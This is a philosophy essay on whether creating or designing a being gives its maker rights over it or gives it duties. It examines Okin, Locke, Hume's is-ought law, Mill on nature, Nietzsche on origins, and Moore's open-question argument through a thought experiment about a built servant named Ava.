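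In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Susan Moller Okin applied the problem to Nozick's own theory, on which a person can acquire unowned materials by labour. Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, reports her objection that anyone who accepts this must also accept that a mother owns the child she creates, at least until it develops certain capacities. Hicks (2020), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, reconstructs a stronger version, in which mothers own their adult children as well. Everyone has a mother, so nobody would own himself. Libertarians believe both that people own themselves and that labour creates property, so Hicks considers the argument devastating for them if it is sound. Okin considered it absurd that mothers would own people, and took this as a reason to reject Nozick's theory.

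Some defenders of the theory answer, as Locke did, that mothers do not really make children. This is even less convincing about mothers than about fathers, given Locke's own description of pregnancy. Others say that the rule about labour has an exception, most naturally for persons. On this view, nobody can come to own a being that can direct its own life, however that being came to exist. This seems right, but it protects the child because of what the child is, so its origin no longer matters. If the exception applies only once the child can direct its own life, the mother owns her baby until then, which most people would find hard to accept. If it applies to every maker, God doesn't own people either.

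### A creator's authority

A theist has a good reply. Premise 2, he can say, is too broad, because an ordinary maker's claim depends on his claim to the materials. If a carpenter builds a table out of Ben's wood without asking, Ben has a strong case for keeping the table. A mother makes a child out of food and her own body, using natural processes that she did not set up. God, on the traditional view, created the world out of nothing and keeps it in existence, so nobody else has any prior claim to the materials. The theist can therefore replace premise 2 with a narrower one:

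2b. Whoever creates a thing out of nothing and keeps it in existence owns it.

No mother, father or engineer has ever done this, so 2b does not support Filmer and avoids Okin's objection. Locke hints at 2b when he says that God alone made living souls at first and still makes them.

However, 2b loses most of the support that ordinary cases gave to premise 2. People who believe that makers own what they make are usually thinking of potters and carpenters, and the theist has just argued that God's case is different. Pots and tables, unlike people, also have no interests of their own. Under 2b, a being that created people out of nothing and sustained them only to torture them would own them. Most theists would deny that it had any right to treat them like this and would add that God is nothing like it, but that reply makes God's goodness part of the reason for his authority.

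The theist can accept this. Goodness cannot be the whole reason, he may say, because a wise and kind stranger has no authority over Ben's child. It takes creation and goodness together:

2c. A perfectly good being has authority over whatever it creates out of nothing.

Locke's reference to an "infinitely wise maker" suggests he had something like this in mind. This is the most plausible version of the maker's right, but it is still a moral premise.

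In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask whether 2c is true because God wills that his creatures obey him. If it is, his willing this gives them a duty only if his will already has authority over them, which is what 2c was supposed to explain. If Ava has no duty to obey Ben, he cannot give her one by ordering her to obey his orders. If 2c is instead true whatever God wills, then his authority depends on at least one moral truth that does not depend on his will.

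Many theists reply that goodness is God's own nature, rather than something he chose or a standard outside him. This explains why he would never command cruelty, but not why creatures have a duty to obey him, since a person can give excellent advice without having a right to obedience. The theist still needs 2c to establish that duty, and the fact of creation does not entail 2c.

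## Hume's objections to reasoning from origin and purpose

In *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, the opening chapter of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from facts to duties without explaining the step. He also objected more directly to arguments from origin and purpose, in discussing a tree that kills its parent, what man is for, and whether suicide defies God's plan. His own theory of property does not rely on a maker's right.

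### The is-ought paragraph

Hume says that in every system of morality he has met, the author begins by reasoning in the ordinary way, and "establishes the being of a God, or makes observations concerning human affairs". His first example of an "is" premise is therefore the existence of a God, which he treats as a factual claim like any other, however much it matters to believers. Locke's workmanship argument begins with a premise of this kind.

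Suddenly, Hume continues, every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". He considers this change hard to notice but extremely important. Because an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume asks the author to point out the new relation and to give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction" from entirely different ones. Hume thinks this small amount of attention would overturn all the common systems of morality and show readers that the difference between vice and virtue does not rest only on how objects are related, and that reason does not perceive it.

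Locke openly states a maker's right, but he hardly justifies it, because he doesn't explain why making a person gives anyone property in that person.

Qu writes in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that, until the middle of the twentieth century, the standard view was that Hume thought nobody could deduce an "ought" from an "is". Pigden explains why Hume would have wanted to establish this. Some philosophers hoped to prove moral truths like theorems in geometry, which would require those truths to be self-evident or to follow logically from self-evident truths. By the end of the chapter containing the is-ought passage, Hume believes he has shown that no substantial moral truth is self-evident. But someone could still hope, as Locke did, to deduce morality from self-evident truths that are not moral, and the passage rules this out. It relies on a principle taught by Hume's logic professor, that the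 conclusion of a valid argument contains no matter absent from the premises. The principle needs refinement, and Russell proves one refined version of the law in *How to Prove Hume's Law*.

Alasdair MacIntyre proposed a different reading in 1959. Botwinick's *Hume on Is-Ought* describes him as taking "seems altogether inconceivable" literally and "deduction" loosely, to mean any inference. On this reading, Hume means that the step from "is" to "ought" looks impossible until someone explains it, and that he can explain it himself. Qu replies that Hume issues a similar challenge about induction when he asks for the reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and there he plainly believes that none exists. Qu also doubts that merely requesting an explanation could "subvert" anything, since pointing out that a colleague's paper needs an argument for one of its premises does not subvert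 the paper. Qu goes further than most defenders of the older view and takes Hume to rule out probable inferences from "is" to "ought" as well as deductions.

Other readers start from the paragraph's last words and take Hume's target to be only the claim that reason alone perceives morality. Just before the paragraph, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice, until he looks into himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. Hume says that calling the murder vicious means only that human nature gives one this feeling. Geoffrey Hunter concluded that for Hume a moral judgement is itself a statement of fact, about the speaker's feelings, so the gap is a problem only for people who think moral judgements are something else. But on this reading, if the neighbour reports that he approves of how Ben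 treats Ava, and his daughter reports that she disapproves, both reports can be true and they do not disagree. Botwinick notes that Hunter saw this difficulty himself.

Pigden's reading seems the best of these, and it also makes sense of the last words of Hume's paragraph. Hume wants to show that reason alone does not discover morality, and ruling out the deduction removes one way it might. But on this reading Hume does not object to the logic of an argument that includes a moral premise, so his paragraph gives no reason to think that 2a, the neighbour's premise that a being built to serve may not refuse, is false.

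### The tree that kills its parent

Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, finds three main bodies of argument before the is-ought paragraph, and the third contains an example about origins. Hume is attacking philosophers who think that reason discovers right and wrong in the relations between things. He chooses a crime that everyone condemns, ingratitude towards parents, in its worst form of killing them. Then he imagines an oak that drops a seed. A sapling springs up below, grows taller than the oak and destroys it. His argument is roughly this:

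1. If the wrongness of killing a parent consisted in certain relations between killer and parent, anything that stood in those relations would do wrong.
2. The sapling stands in the same relations to the oak, which caused it to exist and which it destroyed.
3. The sapling does nothing wrong.
4. Therefore, the wrongness of killing a parent does not consist in those relations.

The example shows that "X produced Y" does not entail "Y owes X something", because the oak produced the sapling but the sapling owes it nothing. Origin may still matter in other cases. Perhaps it creates duties only for beings capable of having them, just as striking a match lights it only if the match is dry.

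Hume anticipates the reply that the tree has no will. He answers that a will is only the cause of the child's action, as the laws of matter are the cause of the sapling's growth, so the relations are the same even though the causes differ.

Hume's comparison of parricide to a sapling that kills its parent oak is not convincing. A murderer can know that his victim is his father and intend to kill him, and a sapling has neither of these relations to an oak. Intention matters here, since a man who faints and falls on his father may cause his death without murdering him. Hume could reply that only four relations admit of demonstration: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. That list excludes intending a death, but it also excludes causing one, and the sapling example depends on causation.

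Hume doesn't believe trees can be wicked either. He says moral good and evil belong only to actions of the mind, and he thinks he can explain why, while his opponents cannot. On his view, a person's character gives us a different kind of pleasure or displeasure from anything a tree gives us, just as good music and good wine please us differently.

He then turns to animals, which do have wills. Incest is a crime in human beings, he says, but innocent in animals, though the relations are the same. If someone answers that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong, Hume objects that this is circular, because it must already be wrong before reason can see that it is. But reason might be needed to have duties in the first place, just as a being must be able to make a promise before it can break one. A being that cannot follow any rule may have no duties at all. In that case the animal does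 nothing wrong, and the reply isn't circular.

The reply about the will therefore succeeds against Hume, and it answers the sapling example on the neighbour's behalf, since Ava has a will. But it doesn't establish the neighbour's conclusion. He now has to say that being built and having a will together produce a duty to serve, and this claim needs as much defence as 2a did. Even Hume's own example concerns gratitude, which is a response to benefits. A child whose parents abandoned him at birth came into existence in the same way as a child whose parents raised him, but he seems to owe them much less.

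### The end of man

Before publishing the third book, Hume showed the manuscript to Francis Hutcheson, the professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow. He answered Hutcheson's comments on 17 September 1739, in a letter that appears in Burton's life of Hume (available from Project Gutenberg). Hume could not accept Hutcheson's sense of the word "natural" because it rested on final causes, the ends for which things exist. He called this "pretty uncertain and unphilosophical". He asked whether man's end was happiness or virtue, whether it lay in this life or the next, and whether man existed for his own sake or for God's. Hume thought that these questions were endless and that his work did not depend on them.

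Hume had a point, because although an eye's structure makes it fairly clear what the eye does for an animal, we can't tell from anything about a whole person which of Hume's alternatives to choose.

In the published book, Hume argues that no sense of "natural" distinguishes virtue from vice. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "common", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality, since both are rare. If it means "not artificial", no virtuous or vicious action is natural, because people perform them all by design. The book leaves out Hutcheson's sense, which a defender of natural purposes would choose, and Hume's only objection to that sense is the one in the letter.

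That objection concerns what we can know. It works against someone who claims to infer God's purposes from human nature, but not against the neighbour, who can read Ben's purposes in Ben's notebooks. To answer the neighbour, Hume would need to show that a known purpose does not create a duty.

In a second letter to Hutcheson, from March 1740, Hume makes an argument that poses a problem for theists who base God's authority partly on his goodness. He writes that if morality depends on sentiment, it "regards only human nature and human life", because we have no experience of what superior beings feel. He says he wishes he could avoid this conclusion. If he is right about sentiment, believers cannot simply assume that their creator is good in the same sense that people are.

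### Providence and suicide

Hume, in *Of Suicide*, asks whether suicide breaks a duty to God, to other people or to oneself. He corrected proofs of the essay for a planned 1755 publication that never appeared. On the first question, his opponents held that suicide intrudes on God's government of the world. According to the Open University's *Do we have a duty to God not to commit suicide?*, this view was so familiar that Hume barely states it, and although he was an agnostic, he argues here from within a religious outlook.

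His main argument goes like this:

1. God governs the world through general laws, and human powers are as much his work as gravity is.
2. Every human action changes what would otherwise have happened under those laws.
3. If changing this were an intrusion on God's government, saving one's own life would be as wrong as ending it.
4. It is not wrong to turn aside a stone that is falling on one's head.
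5. Therefore, changing what would otherwise have happened is not in itself an intrusion, and suicide is not wrong for that reason.

Hume argues that if it would be no crime to divert the Nile or the Danube, it is no crime to divert a few ounces of blood. He mentions people who condemned inoculation against smallpox because they thought it usurped the business of providence. By the same reasoning, he argues, they should also have condemned building houses and sailing.

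Locke said that nobody may wilfully leave his station. Hume imagines an opponent who compares us to sentinels whom God has posted. Hume replies that he owes his birth to a long chain of causes, many of them the voluntary actions of other people. If God guided those actions, God will also guide his suicide, and a man whose life has become unbearable may conclude that God has recalled him. Hume adds that God also placed him in the room where he is sitting, yet he may leave it when he likes.

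The five-step argument is good against anyone who infers a duty simply from how God has arranged things. That arrangement includes a man's despair as well as his heartbeat, so Hume's opponent needs some other way to tell which parts God wants people to leave alone. Hume's remark about being recalled from one's post is much weaker. A commander who leaves the gate unlocked has not given the sentinel permission to go home, and God may likewise not prevent what he forbids. A poisoner could also defend himself by saying that God gave him his powers and guided the causes of his victim's death.

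Hume would not excuse the poisoner. He grants that people can displease God by disturbing society, which he says we learn from the feelings of remorse and blame that God has implanted in us. So even Hume, at least for the sake of argument, infers what God wants from something God put into human nature, as Locke did with the desire for self-preservation. Hume faces the same difficulty as Locke. On the view Hume adopts in the essay, God also implanted the horror of pain that leads some people to kill themselves, so he needs a reason to treat remorse as a better guide to God's wishes.

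Locke's main argument was that people are God's property. Hume answers that if his life were not his own, it would be criminal to risk it as well as to end it, so heroes who risk their lives would be criminals. But permission to risk something doesn't include permission to destroy it, just as someone who borrows a bicycle may ride it in traffic but may not smash it. A better answer would be to deny that creating people makes them God's property.

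### Property as a convention

Hume's theory of property gives this answer, though he doesn't present it as a reply to Locke's theology. He begins the argument in a footnote to his opening chapter, where he responds to William Wollaston. Wollaston had argued that wrongdoing is a kind of lie, so a thief does wrong because he treats another man's goods as if they were his own. Hume replies that this assumes what Wollaston has to explain. The thief's behaviour misrepresents who owns the goods only if somebody already owns them, and property makes no sense without some earlier moral rule.

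Hume, in *Of Morals*, the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, traces the rules of property to a convention. People care mostly about themselves and those close to them, and the things they want are scarce and easy to take. Each person is better off leaving other people's possessions alone if they do the same for him. People come to see this and act on it without promising anything, just as two men in a boat row together without a promise. A person's property is whatever the resulting rules assign to him. The rules may let a carpenter keep the table he made, but without such a rule, making it would not be enough for him to own it.

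On this account, it is hard to see how God could own anyone. The convention of property exists because people need things that others can take from them, but God, as theists usually describe him, needs nothing, and no one can take anything from him.

The account also has a harsh consequence, which Hume accepts in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines rational creatures too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He says humanity would require us to treat them gently, but they would have no property and no claims of justice against us. If Ava were that weak, she would have no such claims against Ben, whether or not she had been made in a workshop.

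### Whether Hume breaks his own rule

So far Hume has only explained why people have rules of property. The Japanese article *ヒュームの‘Is-Ought' Passageについて* quotes his summary, in which self-interest is the original motive for establishing justice, and sympathy with the public interest is the source of our moral approval of it. Both are claims about psychology. But if Hume also means that we ought to respect property, he seems to have derived an "ought" from an "is".

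Aimatsu reports MacIntyre's 1959 argument that if the standard reading of Hume's is-ought paragraph were right, Hume would be the first person to break Hume's law. In MacIntyre's view, Hume moves from the fact that a rule serves the common interest to the conclusion that people ought to keep it, and he needs no extra moral premise because serving the common interest is part of what "ought" means.

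Some of Hume's defenders answer that he only describes how people come to make moral judgements and never makes any himself. Qu finds this unsatisfying and points to the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy, fasting and penance. Hume says these are vices, because they harm or displease the people who have them and everyone else. Many of his contemporaries thought they were virtues, so he was correcting their judgement and not merely describing it.

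Qu prefers W. D. Hudson's 1964 answer, that Hume's arguments have an unstated moral premise. In this case, the premise is that any quality of mind which is harmful and disagreeable to its possessor and to others is a vice. Hume comes close to stating it shortly before, when he says that personal merit consists entirely in qualities that are useful or agreeable. For property, the premise would be something like "people ought to keep rules that serve the common interest". With that premise, Hume's argument is consistent with his law.

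MacIntyre had considered this answer and rejected it because he thought such a premise would be a compressed definition, not a moral principle. This seems wrong, since a starving man can say "the rule against taking bread serves everyone's interest, and I may break it today" without misunderstanding the word "may". Even if MacIntyre were right, the definition would still be a premise, so Hume would not have derived his "ought" by logic alone. Pigden thinks that Hume did accept definitions of this kind, and that they are false.

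Hume's theory of motives makes the step from self-interest to duty harder still. He holds that we approve of an action because of the natural motive behind it, and it isn't clear what natural motive leads a man to return a lost purse when he could safely keep it. Botros (2015), in *Hume, Justice and Sympathy*, criticises several proposed motives, including enlightened self-interest and a settled disposition to be just. Self-interest explains why the man wants other people to follow the rule, but not why he ought to follow it when nobody is looking.

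A convention can also require something that morality does not. The property rules of many societies allowed some people to own others and required a slave who ran away to return. That requirement was a fact about the rules, and it did not follow that he morally ought to go back. Hume could reply that such rules do not serve the common interest, but that depends on whether the common interest includes the slave's, which the rules do not determine.

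## From Mill to Moore: nature, origins and the definition of good

Hume could not tell what human beings are for. A common answer is that we should look at nature and follow it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill asks in *On Nature* (1874) what this advice could mean.

### Following nature

Mill finds two main senses of "nature". In the first, nature is everything that happens, together with the powers and causes that produce it. In the second, it is only what happens without deliberate human action. A steam engine is natural in the first sense, because it works by the expansive force of steam, and artificial in the second. His argument against following nature is a dilemma:

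1. "Nature" means either everything that happens or what happens without deliberate human action.
2. In the first sense, nobody can help following nature, whether he acts well or badly.
3. A rule that everyone obeys whatever he does cannot guide anyone.
4. In the second sense, all deliberate action departs from nature, and useful action improves on it.
5. What happens without human action includes much that would be monstrous if a person did it on purpose.
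6. Therefore, "follow nature" is empty advice in the first sense, and irrational and immoral advice in the second.

Mill distinguishes two senses of "nature". In the first, nature is everything that happens, so everyone follows its laws whatever they do. A man who swallows poison obeys them as exactly as a man who eats his dinner. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet should pay attention to the laws of balance, but he would also be obeying the laws of nature if he fell off. Mill thinks people confuse following nature with studying it, which is sensible whatever one wants to achieve. In the second sense, nature is what happens without human intervention. Ploughing a field and wearing clothes both interfere with nature in this sense, while storms, hunger and disease are natural and kill people in ways that would disgrace a tyrant.

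Step 4 may seem too quick, because a doctor who sets a broken leg changes what would otherwise have happened but is still guided by how legs naturally work. Mill answers that people who take nature as a model always choose which parts of it to copy. The doctor copies the healthy leg and not the infection, which is just as natural, because she wants her patient to walk.

Mill denies that people use "natural" in a third sense, to mean whatever ought to be, though some seem to. If they did, "we ought to follow nature" would only mean that we ought to do what we ought to do, but people who give this advice plainly think they are telling us more.

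An Aristotelian would say that he means something else, namely acting in accordance with what a thing is for. Mill comes closest to addressing this view when he discusses people who look for God's purposes in human impulses and then try to help God achieve them. If God is all-powerful, Mill argues, he intends whatever happens, so anything a person does will fulfil his plan. If God is good but limited, people really can help him, but some of our impulses may be defects he could not prevent. We could then learn what he wants only by working out what promotes the general good. Either way, nobody discovers his duty by first discovering a purpose.

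A theist can reply that an all-powerful God permits some things he does not intend. But the theist then faces Locke's problem of telling which things those are. Mill makes this harder by pointing out that if anything in nature looks designed, it is the equipment animals use to kill and eat each other, and anyone who took that as a guide would conclude that the strong should prey on the weak.

Like Hume's doubts about man's end, this argument does not refute the neighbour, who can read Ben's purposes in his notebooks. Mill is more useful against someone who says that Ava has no rights because she is artificial. In the first sense of "nature" she is as natural as Ben, since human beings only ever move materials into place, and the properties of those materials produce the result. In the second sense she is artificial, but Mill says the same of courage, cleanliness and justice, which people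 acquire only through training. This shows that "artificial" is not a criticism in itself, though it doesn't prove that being artificial never affects a being's rights.

### When purposes change

Suppose Ben's notebooks are ten years old. He built Ava to clean, but for the last five years she has taught his children mathematics. The notebooks explain why she exists, but it is doubtful that they still show what she is for.

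Friedrich Nietzsche, in the *Second Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), turns this into a general rule. He holds that the cause of a thing's existence and its later usefulness are entirely separate, because stronger forces keep taking things over and putting them to new uses. He complains that historians of morals find a use for punishment, such as revenge or deterrence, and assume that someone invented it for that use, just as people used to think that the eye existed from the start for seeing and the hand for grasping.

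Nietzsche thinks the procedures used in punishment are older than their use as punishment, and that they stay fairly fixed while their purposes change. He lists eleven purposes, including compensating the victim, frightening other people and celebrating the defeat of an enemy. He concludes that nobody can now say exactly why people punish. He offers little historical evidence and admits that his list is based on "comparatively small and accidental material".

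If Nietzsche is right, nobody can infer what Ava is for today directly from why Ben made her. But Nietzsche overstates his rule by applying it to everything, since most kettles still do what their makers intended. A thing's usefulness may also explain why it has lasted, even if it doesn't explain how it began, and later theories of function emphasize this.

Still, we can't infer Ava's duties from her current purpose either. If a thief steals her and sets her to picking pockets, then that is what she is for, in Nietzsche's sense, but she has no duty to do it. Someone who thinks that Ben's purpose binds her and the thief's does not must be relying on something besides purpose. Most likely they are appealing again to the maker's right, the idea that Ben owns her because he made her.

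### The genetic fallacy

Nietzsche also claims that the feeling of obligation began in dealings between buyers and sellers, and between creditors and debtors. To conclude from this that nobody has any obligations would be to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by how people came to hold it. G. E. Moore warns against a similar confusion in *Metaphysical Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he distinguishes the cause of our seeing a truth from the reason why it is true. Fear of his teacher may be the only cause of a boy's belief that seven eights are fifty-six, but it is not the reason why the belief is true.

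The origin of a belief can also affect whether someone has good reason to hold it. If Ben believes it is noon because he looked at a stopped clock, he has no good reason to believe it, even if it is noon. Similarly, the neighbour should be less confident in 2a, his premise that a being built to serve may not refuse, if he believes it only because he would like a servant, though that would not make 2a false.

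The neighbour thinks that a fact about Ava's past affects her rights now. His origin argument does not commit the genetic fallacy, because it is not about where a belief came from. No general rule excludes this kind of argument, since many of a thing's properties depend on its past. A forged banknote is not genuine, even if it is physically identical to one that is. If Ben bought one of two identical bicycles and stole the other, he has a right only to the one he bought. This is consistent with supervenience, because a difference in how two things came about is a non-moral difference.

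Other properties do not depend on the past in this way. If a burn hurts Ava, it hurts her whether she was built or born. The neighbour and his critic disagree about whether her right to refuse is more like Ben's right to the bicycle or more like the pain. The critic's claim that her rights can depend only on what she is like now is a moral claim, as is the neighbour's. The critic's claim is more plausible than 2a. Nobody thinks they need to know how Ben was conceived to decide whether they may lock him in a cellar. But the critic still has to argue for his claim, rather than just accuse the neighbour of a fallacy.

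### The open-question argument

The neighbour might try to avoid defending 2a by turning it into a definition. To say that Ava ought to serve, he might claim, is just to say that someone designed her to serve. Moore's open-question argument is the best-known objection to definitions of this kind. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, sets it out in steps, roughly as follows, where "X" stands for any natural or metaphysical description:

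1. People who understand all the words can still sensibly ask "Are X things good?"
2. If "good" and "X" meant the same, this would be obvious on reflection to everyone who understood both.
3. Therefore, "good" does not mean the same as "X".
4. Words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. Therefore, goodness is not the property of being X.

Moore's own example is the definition of "good" as "what we desire to desire". We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and that question is simpler than whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Pigden traces the definition to a paper that Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a society whose secrecy presumably explains why Moore did not name him.

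Moore's argument is about "good". Sinclair (2019) explains that Moore thought the other ethical words could be defined in terms of "good", so applying his test to "rights" and "ought" is an easy extension of his argument.

Suppose someone defines "has rights" as "was created free". An abolitionist can say of a woman whom the law made a slave at birth, "She was not created free, but she has rights all the same", without misunderstanding the word "rights", so the definition is wrong. Its defender may answer that she was created free, whatever the law said. But he is then using "free" to mean something like "having a right not to be enslaved". Asking whether someone created free in that sense has rights would be silly, but nobody could find out that she was created free in that sense just by examining the facts of her birth.

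Suppose someone else defines "ought" as "was designed to", and Ben designed Ava to cheat his customers. On this definition, when Ava asks whether she ought to cheat them, she is asking whether Ben designed her to, which she could settle by reading his notebooks. But she may already have read them and still wonder whether she ought to cheat them.

One use of "ought" comes close to this definition. "This kettle ought to switch itself off" may mean little more than that its designer intended it to. Ava ought to cheat the customers in that sense, but it doesn't follow that she has a duty to, since the kettle has no duties. If the neighbour starts with the kettle's "ought" and ends with a duty, he has changed the meaning of the word.

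Pigden distinguishes the open-question argument from what he calls the Barren Tautology Argument, which Moore took from Henry Sidgwick. If "ought" means "was designed to", then "Ava ought to do what Ben designed her to do" means only that Ava was designed to do what Ben designed her to do. This gives her no reason to do it. The neighbour therefore can't make his principle true by definition and also offer it to Ava as a reason.

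Prior concludes in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* that Moore showed that some naturalists are inconsistent but did not disprove naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural ones. Pigden points out that the Barren Tautology Argument does not work against people who supply a separate reason to act. For example, someone who defines "right" as "commanded by God" can admit that "it is right to obey God" is a tautology and still tell us to obey because God punishes those who don't.

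### Evolution and God's commands

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore criticises Herbert Spencer, who tried to base ethics on evolution. According to Moore, Spencer argues that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, then claims to have shown that the more evolved kinds are morally better. Moore replies that Darwin's theory explains which species survive, not which are best. If the earth gradually cooled, a species we consider much lower than ourselves might outlive us. Moore accepts that evolution may on the whole have been progress, but he insists that this is a moral judgement separate from the biology. He also admits that Spencer is inconsistent, since elsewhere Spencer seems to judge conduct by the pleasure it produces.

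Moore discusses health because it looks like a case where nature determines what is good. If "healthy" only means "normal", he argues, it remains an open question whether health is good, since Shakespeare's excellence was far from normal. If "healthy" implies "good", it no longer has its medical meaning. The same problem affects anyone who derives duties from the normal working of human beings.

Moore's charge of naturalistic fallacy also applies to metaphysical definitions, such as the priest's definition of "good" as "willed by God". In *Metaphysical Ethics* Moore considers the view that "this ought to be" means "this is commanded" by some higher authority. If that were right, he says, nobody could ask whether the authority was righteous, because whatever it commanded would be right by definition. But people can ask this about any authority, including God.

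Moore adds that an authority can be a source of moral obligation only if it commands what is good, and that what it commands would then be good even without the command. This is too strong. When a policewoman waves a driver into the left lane, he acquires a duty to use it, though until then the right lane was just as good. But he has this duty only because drivers ought to obey police officers who are directing traffic. Like the theist's premise 2c, that a perfectly good being has authority over whatever it creates out of nothing, this is a moral premise and not a definition.

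### Frankena's reply

In *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), the American philosopher William Frankena replied that Moore's charge of fallacy assumes what it is supposed to prove. Defining one thing as another is a mistake only if they are different things. Someone who defines a bachelor as an unmarried man has not confused bachelors with anything else, and if goodness is pleasure, someone who says so is not confused either. So Moore must show that a definition is false before he can call it a fallacy.

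Frankena is right that the charge needs proof, but the open-question argument was meant to supply it. Pigden denies that this argument begs the question. Its first premise concerns what people can sensibly ask, and a person can consider that before deciding on any definition. Frankena's complaint has more force against the premise's generality. Moore claims that every definition of "good" leaves an open question, but he examined only some of them, and someone defending a new definition does not have to accept that it leaves one too. This objection doesn't save the definitions of "has rights" and "ought" considered above, because we can test each of them directly, and each fails.

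Premise 2 is also doubtful. Philosophers all understand the word "knowledge", but they have long argued about its definition. If one of their definitions is correct, a definition can be correct without being obvious. Someone with a long and complicated definition of "good" can therefore say that the question seems open only because people have not thought it through. This reply is less help to the neighbour, whose definition is so short that there isn't much to think through.

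### Water and H2O

The most influential reply rejects premise 4. Someone can understand the words "water" and "H2O" and still wonder whether water is H2O, so the two differ in meaning. Yet water is H2O, as chemists discovered by experiment. In the same way, "good" might differ in meaning from every natural description and still name a natural property.

Moore missed this possibility because he did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. Pigden says Bob Durrant was perhaps the first to point out, in 1970, that the argument needs something like premise 4, and that this premise assumes a word's meaning is just the property it stands for. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports a consensus that Moore did not refute every kind of naturalism, though philosophers often defend his open-question argument as an objection to naturalists who rely on the meanings of words.

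The neighbour could therefore give up his definition and claim instead that having a duty to do something is the same property as having a maker who designed you to do it, whatever the words mean.

If this were true, it would count against the fact-value distinction, since Ava's duty would be an ordinary fact about her history. But it would not refute Hume's law. "There is H2O in the glass" does not by logic alone entail "there is water in the glass", because the inference also needs the premise that water is H2O. Likewise, deducing Ava's duty from Ben's notebooks would also require the neighbour's claim about what duties are.

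The comparison with water also does not show that any particular identification of properties is correct. Chemists had evidence for theirs. People could already recognise water by what it does, such as filling rivers and quenching thirst. Chemists found that samples of it consist of H2O, whose structure explains much of how water behaves. To argue in the same way, the neighbour would first have to say how we recognise duties, perhaps as things a person deserves blame for neglecting without an excuse. He would then have to show that a maker's design plays this role wherever there is a duty.

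Having a duty to do something is clearly not the same as having been designed to do it. If Ben has promised to help a friend move house, he has a duty to help, though nobody designed him to. If Ben designed Ava to poison people, she would deserve no blame for refusing. Having rights also differs from having been created free, since the woman born into slavery has rights. The neighbour could reject some of these judgements because they are moral ones, but he would then have to say that Ava deserves blame for not poisoning anyone.

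A more cautious defender might claim only that Ben's duty consists in his having made a promise, while Ava's consists in Ben's having designed her to serve. Coins and banknotes are similarly both money, though they are made of different materials. Duties that come from promises would then be no objection. But the defender has to explain how being designed to serve could bind Ava as a promise binds Ben, since Ben chose to make his promise and Ava had no say in her design. The defender also has to explain why design creates a duty for Ava when Ben's parents, who had him so that he would work the farm, created no such duty for him. Chemists could point to how H2O behaves, but nothing in Ben's notebooks explains why Ava would deserve blame for refusing to serve, unless the reader already accepts 2a.

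## Functional words, promises and natural goodness, 1956–2008

In the second half of the twentieth century, several philosophers modelled moral judgements on ordinary ones, such as the judgement that a watch is bad if it loses an hour a day. The neighbour can use the same model. He says that Ava is a servant, and that a servant who refuses to clean is a bad servant.

A standard for good servants measures only how well someone serves. The neighbour also thinks that Ben may overrule Ava's refusal. So even if the model works, he still has to show how a conclusion about what other people owe her follows from that standard.

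### "Good" and the noun it goes with

The British philosopher Peter Geach thought that Moore and his followers had misunderstood the grammar of "good". His paper *Good and Evil* (1956) starts from the difference between a red book and a big flea. A red book is red and is a book, but a big flea is big only for a flea, so it is not a big animal. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he claims that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

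Geach argues that a thing cannot be simply good, only a good car, a good knife or a good something else. He gives the example of a car seen from a distance. One man can see that the thing is red, and his colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, so together they know that it is a red car. Nobody could find out that it is a good car by combining one person's knowledge that it is good with another's knowledge that it is a car.

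Geach compares "good" to "the square of" to explain why Moore could not find one natural property that all good things share. We don't multiply every number by the same number to get its square, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and each number's square is fixed. Similarly, once we know what knives are, what counts as a good knife is fixed and doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Someone who calls a man a good burglar describes his skill and need not admire it.

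Geach probably goes too far in saying "always". A nuclear missile can be an excellent missile, but someone can think it bad that it exists. Still, the neighbour needs only the weaker claim that "good servant" works like "good knife", and this seems right.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher whom Geach had criticized, held that to call something good is mainly to commend it. In his 1957 reply, he explains Geach's examples by what he calls functional words, whose meaning we can't fully explain without saying what the thing is for. "Hygrometer" is one, since a person who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity doesn't know what the word means. Such words imply a standard for judging the thing, but Hare denies that "man" is a functional word.

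To show what would go wrong if it were, he imagines people who use "horse" to mean "charger", a horse for riding into battle. In their usage, a horse that throws its rider is a bad horse. But if the horse could talk, it might answer that it is only a hoofed animal with a flowing mane and never claimed to be a charger. Ava can talk, and she may likewise agree that she is a bad servant but add that she isn't trying to be a good one.

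Geach admits that "good man" and "good human act" are harder cases than "good knife". He thinks the difficulty can be overcome but doesn't show how. He also asks why being told that adultery is a bad human act should deter a man about to commit it. In his view, the only relevant answer to "Why shouldn't I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. Someone who doesn't play tennis has no reason to care about bad tennis strokes, but everyone has to choose how to act, so everyone has a use for knowing which ways of acting are bad.

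Geach adds that a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act, which counts against the neighbour. Scrubbing the floor may be what a good servant would do now, but it doesn't follow that it would be a good thing for Ava to do. She can avoid choosing how to serve, but not how to act.

### Sea captains and watches

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre offers counterexamples to the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". One, which he credits to the logician Arthur Prior, is the inference from "he is a sea captain" to "he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do". Prior also devised a more general dilemma for defenders of the rule.

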